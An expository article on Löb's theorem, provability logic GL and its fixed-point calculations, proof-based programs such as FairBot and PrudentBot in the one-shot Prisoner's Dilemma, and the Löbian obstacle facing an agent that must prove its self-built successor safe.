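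### Explaining the proof through a paradox

Of the explanations written for non-logicians, the one that starts from Curry's paradox best shows why the proof works, and Levine's most clearly explains what the theorem can be used for. The cartoon guide is most useful for testing whether one has understood the theorem.

Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose it is true. Then if it is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we supposed it is true, he exists. This reasoning shows that *if* the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence says, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

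The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) traces this family of paradoxes to a 1942 paper by Haskell Curry and to Löb's paper. Löb added the paradox at the end of his paper, at the referee's suggestion, and observed that it doesn't use the word "not". The entry's notes report that the logician Johan van Benthem saw a "strange anti-parallel" with Gödel, who had turned a paradox about truth into a theorem about provability, while Löb went in the opposite direction.

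If we replace "true" with "provable in PA" and "Santa Claus exists" with φ, the paradoxical sentence becomes ψ. The argument then breaks at one step, because supposing that ψ is provable gives us only a *proof* of φ (line 6 of the table), and we want φ itself. In the paradox, nobody doubts the step from "'Santa Claus exists' is true" to "Santa Claus exists". For provability in PA, the matching step needs justification, and the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, □φ → φ, supplies it. The comparison shows where the odd sentence ψ comes from and why the theorem needs its hypothesis. Arbital explains the theorem this way, with "I am Santa Claus" as the sentence to prove.

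PA does not contain the paradox, though a reader may suspect that it does. Yudkowsky notes that it doesn't because ψ is about proof within a system, not about truth. For this to hold, □ must mean exactly "provable in the system". If it meant "provable by any correct argument", it would be hard to deny that everything provable is true, and the argument would again prove anything. Philosophers call this version the validity Curry paradox, and they have not agreed on a solution.

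### The cartoon guide and its puzzle

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, drew the guide with Marcello Herreshoff. It presents PA as a trusted friend and each theorem as something the friend says in a speech bubble. Its ten-step proof is essentially the one in the table. The guide carefully distinguishes the Löb *sentence* (ψ here) from the Löb *hypothesis* (that PA proves □φ → φ), a difference beginners often miss. We can always construct the sentence, but this doesn't mean we can prove it.

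The drawings are less helpful with ⊢ and □. An outer speech bubble stands for ⊢ and a bubble inside it for □. One reader complained that this makes □ look like a second use of ⊢. Another noticed that the justification for step 9 leaves out step 8, which could stop a newcomer who is checking every reference.

The friendly opening can also lead readers to mistake the hypothesis for a belief about PA. Löb's theorem requires a *proof in PA* of □φ → φ. Because we trust PA, we accept □φ → φ for every φ, including 1 + 2 = 5. But our trust, however well founded, doesn't supply the proof, so we can't use the theorem to derive 1 + 2 = 5. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* may mislead readers in a similar way when it describes PA as having a problem of self-trust.

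A puzzle under Yudkowsky's 2008 post of *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* tests the same distinctions. It goes as follows. Löb's theorem shows that whenever we have □C → C, we can prove C. The deduction theorem, a basic result of logic, states that if we can prove B by assuming A, then "if A, then B" is a theorem. So (□C → C) → C is a theorem for every C. Now take a C that has no proof. Since □C is false, □C → C is true, and therefore C is true. So every statement without a proof is true, including 2 = 1.

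Some readers answered that we can't be sure 2 = 1 has no proof, since PA cannot prove its own consistency. But the argument would still show that if PA is consistent, then 2 = 1, which is also absurd.

The error is in the use of the deduction theorem. Yudkowsky wanted readers to name the step of Löb's proof that blocks this use, and two of them identified step 8 of the cartoon, where the proof applies verification to a line that depends on the hypothesis. The table does the same at line 10. Verification applies only to theorems of PA. If PA proves □C → C, everything we derive from it is a theorem of PA, so the step is valid. If we only *assume* □C → C, we are working in a larger theory, and what we derive may have no proof in PA. When C is "2 = 1", the larger theory is PA plus "PA is consistent", which doesn't prove 2 = 1 if PA is sound.

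The formalized version, □(□C → C) → □C, does hold. After thinking about the puzzle for hours, one reader asked why we can't remove the outer box from both sides. The reply was that the proof would then need "if X, then □X" in place of internal verification, and that isn't true in general.

Another long exchange was about the word "if". A commenter insisted that nobody could prove "if PA proves that 6 is prime, then 6 is prime", because PA proves no such thing and 6 is not prime. He read "if" as in "if George Washington was my mother". Larry D'Anna, one of the two who had solved the puzzle, explained that in mathematics "if A, then B" means only "either not A, or B". So the conditional is true, and standard set theory can prove it, but Löb's theorem shows that PA can't if it is consistent.

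### Starting from what the theorem is for

*An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, a set of notes by Patrick LaVictoire introduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), is for people who have done some mathematical proofs and some programming but have never studied logic or heard of the theorem. It starts with the problem of trust in successors, then covers self-copying programs, the theorem and its uses.

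This answers a complaint from at least one reader of the cartoon guide, who couldn't see what any of it was for. But it also prompted argument, and much of the online discussion of the notes was about whether AI systems would reason by deduction at all. On the theorem itself, one reader spent fifteen minutes on the remark that if we could prove that mathematics never proves a contradiction, mathematics would prove one. The reader needed to know that "not A" is equivalent to "if A, then a contradiction", and LaVictoire promised to add a sentence about it. Another asked whether the theorem simply shows that you can't prove you are not insane, which is closer to Gödel's second theorem.

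Levine starts with two copies of FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and uses Löb's theorem to work out what they do. Levine distinguishes ⊢ from □ before stating the theorem, then warns that the hypothesis concerns what PA can prove about itself, not merely what we believe about PA. The example makes this warning easy to remember. If φ is "both copies cooperate", PA can prove □φ → φ by examining the programs, which cooperate when they find the right proof, so nobody has to trust PA.

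Levine does not prove the theorem, so a reader who wants to know why it holds will also need the table or the paradox. But the example shows that a proof of □φ → φ can come before a proof of φ. For the two programs, we find a proof of □φ → φ while we still have no idea how to prove φ, and the eleven lines of the table turn it into a proof of φ. The other accounts tend to suggest the opposite order, because they present the theorem as a limit on PA, which can prove □φ → φ only if it "already" proves φ.

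## How does provability logic turn self-reference into a calculation?

Löb's theorem shows that two copies of FairBot cooperate, because PA can prove that if "both copies cooperate" is provable, then it is true. Other pairs of programs produce other self-referential sentences, and each might need a new proof as tricky as the one in the table. Provability logic replaces these proofs with a routine calculation you can do on paper.

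The routine is possible because the proof of Löb's theorem uses only the diagonal lemma and the three derivability conditions, and no details of code numbers or the axioms of PA. Logicians can therefore treat □ as a symbol with its own laws, alongside "and", "or" and "if", which gives a *modal* logic. In the best-known modal logics, □A means "necessarily A" or "someone knows that A", but here it means "PA proves A". The letters p and q stand for any sentences of arithmetic, ¬ for "not" and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ is the consistency sentence Con.

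### The laws of GL

The standard provability logic is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, it has three kinds of axiom:

- every formula that is true just because of what "and", "or", "not" and "if" mean, such as "p or ¬p"
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), which is the chaining condition
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is the formalized version of Löb's theorem

GL also has two inference rules. From A and A → B, one may infer B. If A is a theorem of GL, so is □A.

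Internal verification, □A → □□A, is missing from the list because it follows from the rest. Let B be "A and □A". Since B includes A, □B implies □A. So if A holds, □B implies both A and □A, which is B. Thus A implies □B → B. The second rule and chaining then show that □A implies □(□B → B), which implies □B by Löb's axiom. Since B includes □A, □B implies □□A.

GL does not have □A → A as an axiom. Logics of necessity and knowledge usually do, since whatever is necessary is true and nobody can know a falsehood. Adding it to GL would produce a contradiction in four lines:

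1. □⊥ → ⊥, by the new axiom
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥), by the second rule, since line 1 would be a theorem
3. □⊥, by Löb's axiom and line 2
4. ⊥, by lines 1 and 3

Line 1 is another way of writing Con, which PA cannot prove, so it is not one of the laws that PA can prove about its own proofs. Reading □A as "the agent knows A" is risky for the same reason, since an agent can know A only if A is true. The Stanford entry calls combining the two notions in one system misguided.

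GL also proves that □¬□A implies □⊥ for any A. In other words, if PA proved that some sentence has no proof in PA, PA would be inconsistent. The earlier difficulty with DefectBot is an example.

### Solovay's theorem

To apply a formula of GL to arithmetic, we replace each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and each □ with PA's formula for provability. The result is called an instance of the GL formula. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves all of its instances.

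It was already clear that PA proves every instance of every theorem of GL, because PA proves every instance of the axioms and the rules preserve this property. Solovay proved the converse, which shows that the list of axioms is complete. GL proves every general law about provability in PA that PA can prove and that we can write with □ and the ordinary connectives.

GL is useful in practice because it is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether GL proves any given modal formula. The memory this takes grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. By contrast, no algorithm can determine for every sentence of arithmetic whether PA proves it.

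When GL does not prove a formula, the theorem shows only that PA fails to prove some instance of it. For example, GL does not prove the formula p, but this does not settle whether PA proves Goldbach's conjecture. A formula with no letters, such as ¬□⊥, has only one instance, so PA proves that instance exactly when GL proves the formula.

### Small diagrams

The algorithm looks for a diagram in which the formula is false. Such a diagram, called a Kripke model after the philosopher Saul Kripke, consists of finitely many points, called *worlds*, with arrows between some of them. Each letter is true or false at each world. "And", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual within a world, and □A is true at a world if A is true at every world that an arrow from it reaches. For GL, the arrows must meet two conditions:

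- They are transitive, so if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, an arrow also leads from u to w.
- They contain no loops, so nobody who follows arrows can return to the same world.

Since the diagram is finite and has no loops, every path of arrows ends at a world with no outgoing arrows. At such an end world, □A is true for every A, even ⊥, because no arrow leads to a world where A is false. If p is false at an end world, □p is still true there, so □p → p fails.

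In an end world, PA seems to prove a contradiction. The same happens in some of the structures with infinitely large "numbers". Henk's *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL* makes the comparison exact by matching any finite diagram for GL with one whose worlds are structures that satisfy PA's axioms.

Löb's axiom holds at every world of such a diagram. Suppose □A is false at a world w, so A is false at some world that w reaches. Among the worlds that w reaches where A is false, pick one, v, that has no arrow to another of them. Since arrows are transitive, w also reaches every world that v reaches, so A is true at all of those and □A is true at v. But A is false at v, so □A → A is false there, and □(□A → A) is false at w. The axiom can fail if we allow loops. Suppose a diagram has a single world with an arrow to itself, and A is false there. Then □A is false, which makes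 □A → A true. Since the world reaches only itself, □(□A → A) is also true, and the axiom fails.

In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved that GL's theorems are exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such diagram. He didn't know that GL was connected to arithmetic. Solovay used Segerberg's result five years later. If GL doesn't prove a formula, the formula is false at some world of some diagram. Solovay showed how to imitate that diagram with sentences of arithmetic, which gives an instance of the formula that PA doesn't prove.

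For example, a model with three worlds shows that GL doesn't prove the formula "□p or □¬p". The starting world has arrows to two end worlds, and p is true at one and false at the other, so neither □p nor □¬p is true at the starting world. By Solovay's theorem, there is then a sentence of arithmetic for which PA doesn't prove the corresponding instance of the formula. PA is therefore incomplete, because it can neither prove nor refute that sentence. A proof either way would let PA verify one half of the instance.

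### The fixed-point theorem

Gödel's sentence solves the equation p ↔ ¬□p and Henkin's solves p ↔ □p, in the sense that PA proves each equivalence with the sentence in place of p. In *The fixed point theorem*, a chapter of his textbook *The Logic of Provability*, Boolos (1994) calls the theorem about such equations the most striking application of modal logic to the study of provability. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin found the theorem independently in 1975.

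Let A(p) be a modal formula in which p occurs only under □. The theorem states that there is a formula H, containing only letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves H ↔ A(H). Any two such solutions are equivalent in GL. As Barasz and colleagues spell out, uniqueness carries over to arithmetic, so if two sentences solve the same equation, PA proves them equivalent, however they were constructed.

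The condition on p rules out equations such as p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution, and p ↔ p, which every sentence solves. When p occurs only under □, its truth at a world depends on its truth at the worlds the arrows lead to, so we can work upwards from the end worlds without going in a circle.

An equation of this kind defines p implicitly, and H defines it explicitly. In *speaking of provability logic*, a post to a logic mailing list, Smorynski (2012) recalls that de Jongh and Löb proved uniqueness before anyone had found H. He suggested that H should follow by Beth's theorem, a general result that turns implicit definitions into explicit ones, but nobody had yet proved that theorem for this logic. Sambin's own proof manipulated formulas. In the same discussion, Sambin (2012) remembers that Boolos preferred a later proof by his student Lisa Reidhaar-Olson, which uses diagrams.

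### Solving equations world by world

If p is the only letter in the equation, p's value at a world depends only on the length of the longest path of arrows from that world. A single chain therefore covers every case. World 0 is an end world, world 1 has an arrow to world 0, world 2 has arrows to worlds 1 and 0, and so on. On this chain, □A is true at a world if A is true at all lower-numbered worlds.

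Here is the calculation for Gödel's equation, p ↔ ¬□p.

1. At world 0, □p is true, as every □ formula is. So ¬□p is false, and p is false.
2. At world 1, □p requires p to be true at world 0, and it isn't. So □p is false and p is true.
3. At world 2 and every later world, □p is false because p is still false at world 0. So p is true.

So p is false at world 0 and true everywhere else. The formula □⊥ is true at world 0 and false wherever there is a lower world, which makes p equivalent to ¬□⊥. The earlier proof of the second theorem needed only one direction, that Con implies Gödel's sentence, but the calculation shows that PA proves the two equivalent.

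Henkin's equation is p ↔ □p. At world 0, □p is true, so p is true there. Then □p is true at world 1, so p is true there too, and the same holds at every later world. H is therefore "true", and PA proves Henkin's sentence, as Löb found.

The equation p ↔ □¬p describes a sentence that is true exactly when PA refutes it. At world 0, □¬p is true, so p is true. At every later world, □¬p is false because ¬p fails at world 0, so p is false. □⊥ is also true only at world 0, so the sentence is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent".

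The last row of the table adds an equation with two boxes, which takes one more step to settle. Informally, its sentence is "PA does not prove that I am provable".

| Equation | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | true | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p | true | true | true | true | true |
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | false | □⊥ |
| p ↔ ¬□□p | false | false | true | true | ¬□□⊥ |

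If the equation contains n boxes, the truth values always stop changing by world n. Every □ formula is true at world 0. Once one becomes false, it stays false, because later worlds have arrows to all the same worlds and more. The □ formulas also determine everything else at a world, including p. So if no □ formula changes between one world and the next, the two worlds have the same truth values, and so do all later worlds. Each step before that point makes at least one of the n □ formulas false, so there can be at most n such steps. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* applies the same fact to programs that act on proofs, whose behaviour must become constant along an infinite chain.

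We can turn any pattern that settles into a formula by combining labels for individual worlds. If □ⁿ means n boxes in a row, then □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true at worlds 0 to n, so "□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ and ¬□ⁿ⊥" is true only at world n and can serve as its label. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* works through the first two equations this way, but its label for world n is missing the ¬.

### From the chain to the natural numbers

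If PA is sound, the value that p settles on is its actual truth value, even though none of these worlds represents the natural numbers. A sound PA doesn't prove ⊥, nor does it prove that it proves ⊥, and so on, so □⊥, □□⊥ and all the longer versions are false of the natural numbers. Each of them is also false far enough along the chain. Since the solution is built only from such formulas and ordinary connectives, its truth value far enough along the chain is the same as its truth value for the natural numbers. Gödel's and Henkin's sentences are therefore true, and "PA refutes me" is false.

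PA proves a sentence of this kind if it is true at every world, and refutes it if it is false at every world. Gödel's sentence and "PA refutes me" each change value after world 0, so PA can neither prove nor refute them. Adding Con as an axiom rules out world 0, because Con is false there. The stronger theory proves Gödel's sentence and refutes the other. To prove the sentence in the last row, we need the further axiom ¬□□⊥, which also rules out world 1.

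### When the equation has other letters

The theorem also covers equations with letters besides p, but a single chain is no longer enough to solve them. Arbital gives a method that works on the formula directly. If p occurs under only one outermost □, you replace that whole boxed part with "true", simplify, and substitute the result for p in the original formula.

For p ↔ ¬□p, replacing □p with "true" gives ¬true, which is ⊥. Putting ⊥ in place of p gives ¬□⊥, as before. The method works because a boxed part □D is false only at a world that reaches one where D fails. If D fails at a world but holds at every world it reaches, then □D is true at that world and at all the worlds it reaches. So p and its replacement agree at all of these worlds, and D still fails at the first one when the replacement is substituted for p.

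The Curry-style sentence ψ from the proof of Löb's theorem satisfies ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Replacing □ψ with "true" on the right-hand side leaves φ, and substituting φ for ψ in the original right-hand side gives □φ → φ. So ψ is equivalent in PA to the conditional that Löb's theorem assumes PA proves. The Stanford entry takes the fixed-point theorem to mean that self-reference "is not really necessary" for equations of this kind. The diagonal lemma produces a sentence that solves the equation, and the calculation then finds an equivalent sentence that doesn't refer to itself.

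### What GL cannot express

In GL, □A means that a proof of A exists, however long, so GL cannot express that a program finds a proof before a time limit, or that one proof comes before another, as Rosser's sentence requires. The same laws hold for many theories besides PA, including much weaker ones, provided they have enough induction, prove that 2ˣ exists for every x, and prove no false claim that a number with a simple checkable property exists. Results in GL therefore apply widely, but GL cannot tell those theories apart.

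GL has no quantifiers, so it can't express "for every number" or "for every opponent". It also can't distinguish proving something of each number separately from proving it of all numbers at once. Adding quantifiers removes most of what makes GL useful. The obvious version loses the fixed-point property, and Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no program can list the quantified formulas whose instances PA always proves. More recently, Ana de Almeida Borges and Joost Joosten found a decidable fragment, but it lacks "not" and "if". Barasz and colleagues leave open how to study an agent that cooperates only with opponents it can prove to be unexploitable, since unexploitability involves every possible program.

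GL also has no degrees of confidence. It distinguishes only between sentences that have a proof and sentences that don't, so it treats a conjecture with overwhelming evidence the same as one that nobody has examined. Barasz and colleagues list probabilistic reasoning among their open problems too, and expect it to bring in the complications of bargaining, because agents could then randomize their choices.

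## Why do two programs that search for proofs cooperate?

When two programs that search for proofs play each other, their moves satisfy equations like those solved above, so the same calculation gives the outcome. The game is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0.

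Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could score more by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect form an equilibrium. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard showed in the 1980s that there are also cooperative equilibria, and Moshe Tennenholtz showed this again in 2004.

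All three used a program now known as CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 points each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither player gains by changing. Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to prove a much more general *folk theorem*. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it, the players can reach in equilibrium any payoffs that independent strategies could produce in the original game, as long as no player gets less than the others could hold them down to.

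CliqueBot's cooperation is fragile because it depends on the exact text of the opponent's program rather than its behaviour. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that an extra space would break it, as would writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if they are equal, cooperate, else defect". Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee his in the language of computability theory, so the two would have defected against each other, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to anticipate every program on it.

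### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. If PA is sound, it proves only truths, so no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate because of Löb's theorem, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The programs need not be copies, so suppose that two people wrote them in different languages. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second program cooperates with the first".

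1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.
2. If "A and B" has a proof, then so do A and B separately. So PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. By line 1, □A and □B together imply A and B. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

FairBot's search never ends if no proof exists. FairBotₖ, which searches only proofs up to length k, always finishes, and two copies of it cooperate if k is large enough.

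Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between two FairBots, which would seem consistent because both would defect if neither found a proof. The theorem does so only because FairBot searches for proofs of *cooperation*. The opposite program, CupodBot, cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. With "defects" in place of "cooperates", the same four lines show that two CupodBots defect against each other. CupodBot also loses to FairBot. PA cannot prove that CupodBot cooperates, because that would require proving that some sentence has no proof, so FairBot defects. For the same reason, PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, so CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. Cooperation therefore depends on how the programmers write the test, and a more trusting default leads to a worse result. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues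 (2026) settle the match between CupodBot and FairBot for versions with limited proof length and check their results in the proof assistant Lean.

According to Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different theories, so programmers who never met need not choose the same axioms. Both theories must prove everything that some common theory proves, and the common theory must be strong enough for Löb's theorem and for the reasoning in line 3. For example, PA can serve as the common theory for one FairBot that uses PA plus Con and another that uses PA plus "not Con", although these theories contradict each other. If PA proves that both programs cooperate, each program's own theory proves it too, so both cooperate. PA can verify this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that both cooperate, and therefore both do. However, unsound axioms are more of a danger than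 different ones, because the FairBot with the false axiom can be exploited by the program described earlier, which cooperates only after finding a contradiction in PA.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and gets 3 points where it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates with an opponent only if both of these hold:

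- **Cooperation test:** PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- **DefectBot test:** PA plus Con proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. The table shows how it plays, with its own points first.

| Opponent | Cooperation test | DefectBot test | PrudentBot | Opponent's move | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
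| FairBot | pass | pass | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| CooperateBot | pass | fail | defects | cooperates | 4, 0 |
| DefectBot | fail | pass | defects | defects | 1, 1 |
| PrudentBot | pass | pass | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |

To calculate these results, we use the fact that PA plus Con proves a sentence exactly when PA proves "if Con, then that sentence".

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. CooperateBot passes the cooperation test, because PA proves that it cooperates. But it also cooperates with DefectBot, so "CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ⊥, and the DefectBot test becomes □(Con → ⊥). This is equivalent to □□⊥, the statement that PA proves itself inconsistent. On the chain of worlds, □□⊥ is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on, so CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test.

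FairBot passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test. It cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which is equivalent to □⊥. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to Con, and the test becomes □(Con → Con), which holds. Only the cooperation test remains, so PrudentBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that FairBot does. FairBot likewise cooperates if and only if PA proves that PrudentBot does. These are the same equations as for two FairBots, so both programs cooperate.

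**PrudentBot.** DefectBot passes the cooperation test only if PA is inconsistent, so "PrudentBot defects against DefectBot" is also equivalent to Con. PrudentBot passes its own DefectBot test, which leaves Henkin's equation, p ↔ □p, whose solution is "true".

This last case shows why the DefectBot test uses the stronger theory. If the test used PA alone, passing it would require PA to prove Con, and two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

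Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer readers who may prefer FairBot's generosity. A person with a cold would rather stay at home than infect friends, and the cold virus could mutate and put that person in hospital, but won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. If the person cared about the virus as much as about friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

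### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are *modal agents*, which decide by evaluating a formula of provability logic. The letters in the formula stand for the opponent's moves against the agent itself and against a fixed, finite list of simpler modal agents. Each letter must occur under a □, so the agent acts only on what PA can prove.

Barasz and colleagues use the fixed-point theorem to prove that when two modal agents meet, their formulas alone determine both moves. They also prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that those opponents behave alike against every program. CliqueBot can treat such opponents differently, so it is not a modal agent.

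Another of their theorems explains why PrudentBot has to consider DefectBot at all. Suppose a modal agent's formula mentions only the opponent's move against the agent itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then cooperates in return, and PA can prove that too. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so the formula gives the same result for both opponents, and the agent cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

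LaVictoire and colleagues describe a program, written by two of them, that computes the outcomes. They call it efficient but state no bound on its running time. We can derive one from the chain of worlds. If the equations for a match, including those for the simpler agents, contain n boxes in total, every value settles by world n, so the calculation needs at most n + 1 rounds. Each round evaluates every equation once, so at worst the work grows roughly as the square of the equations' total size. We can therefore quickly calculate what two modal agents would do, even when the proof searches that define them would take far too long to run.

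No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent, because for any program X there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. This is still true if the game is restricted to modal agents. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that PA can prove cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, but they found no formal way to exclude it.

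The approach also works less well in other games. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that for any finite set of modal agents in this game, the other player has a modal agent that beats them all, so no equilibrium exists. Equilibria do exist if the agents can randomize their moves.

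### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem. His lemma, which has a six-line proof, states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". □x → x then means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma's hypothesis is that the group will cooperate if it can verify that it is trustworthy.

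1. x → (□x → x), since "if A, then B" is true whenever B is true
2. □x → □(□x → x), by verification and chaining from line 1
3. □(□x → x) → x, the assumption
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3
5. □(□x → x), by verification of line 4
6. x, from lines 3 and 5

The proof uses only two of the three derivability conditions, verification and chaining. Löb's theorem also needs internal verification and the self-referential sentence ψ.

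In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch applies the lemma to three programs. Let E be the statement that all three cooperate. Each program cooperates if it can prove □E → E, where □E means that all three programs' proof systems prove E. So if all three can prove □E → E, then E is true. The lemma assumes this implication, and E follows from it. Critch calls this proof roughly three times shorter than one that starts by proving Löb's theorem, counting about six lines of logic against about eighteen.

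This comparison is fair for someone who knows neither result, but someone who already knows Löb's theorem needs only four lines to prove that two FairBots cooperate. Critch's programs look for a proof of □E → E, whereas FairBot looks for a proof of E. If they all use PA, the two tests succeed in exactly the same cases, because the formalized version of Löb's theorem turns a proof of □E → E into a proof of E. One reader worried that Critch's programs would also cooperate after proving that E has *no* proof, since □E → E would then be trivially true. That can't happen if PA is consistent, because a consistent PA never proves that a sentence has no proof.

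So in PA the lemma gives a simpler proof but no new behaviour. Its weaker assumptions could matter more if □ meant something other than proof. Abram Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* replaces □x with B(x), which means that x has a probability above some fixed threshold. Chaining then fails. If a → b and a each have a probability above 0.9, we can conclude only that b's probability is above 0.8, and repeated steps weaken the conclusion further. This blocks the proof of Löb's theorem. Payor's proof uses chaining only at line 2, where the implication is a theorem. If a → b is a theorem, b is at least as probable as a, so B(a) implies B(b) and the proof still works.

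Demski assumes that theorems have probability 1 and that b is at least as probable as a whenever a → b is a theorem. It is an open question whether a sensible theory can obey both rules when its sentences refer to their own probabilities. Giving every sentence probability 1 satisfies the rules but is useless. A follow-up post claimed that a 2012 framework by Paul Christiano would work. The post's author later added a correction, saying that the framing was somewhat confused and shouldn't be taken literally, but stood by some of the intuitions. The probabilistic lemma is therefore best treated as conditional on the two rules.

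### Simulation instead of proof

Two programs that always simulate each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a little randomness. Its ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, until some program in the chain cooperates immediately. This takes 1/ε programs on average. Every earlier program copies that move, so both players cooperate.

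However, DefectBot can exploit this program with probability ε. DefectBot then averages 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε points, which does not exceed the 3 points from cooperation as long as ε is at most 2/3. This matches the limit in Oesterheld's equilibrium result.

Cooper and colleagues argue that simulation is more practical than proof search. If the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output, and FairBot would defect even if the network was going to cooperate. Running the network is much easier. But with more than two players, the simulations can multiply without end. With three, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one when ε is small. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which lets them coordinate how deep the simulations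 go. The programs can then reach essentially all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation-based programs can't reach all of these payoffs without shared randomness.

Programs that use different methods can still cooperate. Oesterheld proves this for FairBot and the ε-grounded program with another short use of Löb's theorem. If PA proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded program, whether it cooperates immediately or copies FairBot's move. By Löb's theorem, both therefore cooperate. PrudentBot needs a small change because it tests whether its opponent is certain to defect against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. The revised PrudentBot accepts a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least a set probability,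 which must be no higher than 1 − ε.

These results support the claim that such programs are more robust than CliqueBot, which cooperates with none of them. But "robust" still has no formal definition here. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist at a conference had found this strange, and that it is hard to specify which differences between programs should be harmless.

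## Why can an agent that relies on proofs not trust its successor?

An agent that builds its own replacement needs a proof about everything the replacement will do, while FairBot needs a proof about only one move by one opponent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case of self-replacement in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They call an agent design *tiling* if agents of that design approve building more agents of the same design, so that it repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

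The agent in this model has a goal and a theory T, such as PA, that can describe the agent's surroundings. Let Safe(b) be the sentence "doing b either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters". The agent may do b only if it finds a proof of Safe(b) in T. One possible act is to build a successor that has the same goal, theory and rule but finds proofs faster.

### The Löbian obstacle

Before building the successor, the parent must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The natural argument has four lines.

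1. The successor does an act only after finding a proof in T that the act is safe. The parent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. So for every act b, if the successor does b, then □Safe(b).
3. For every act b, if □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
4. So everything the successor does is safe.

The argument fails at line 3. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if □Safe(b), then Safe(b)" only for acts that T already proves safe. Suppose T proves that cutting the power to a hospital is not safe. As with 1 + 2 = 5 in PA, T can't prove line 3 for this act without proving its own consistency. The parent therefore can't rule out that the successor will find a proof that cutting the power is safe, and then cut it.

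Anyone who believes that T is sound accepts line 3 and can conclude that the successor is safe. But the parent may act only on proofs in T, and T doesn't prove that the successor is safe, so the obstacle makes the parent too cautious rather than dangerous.

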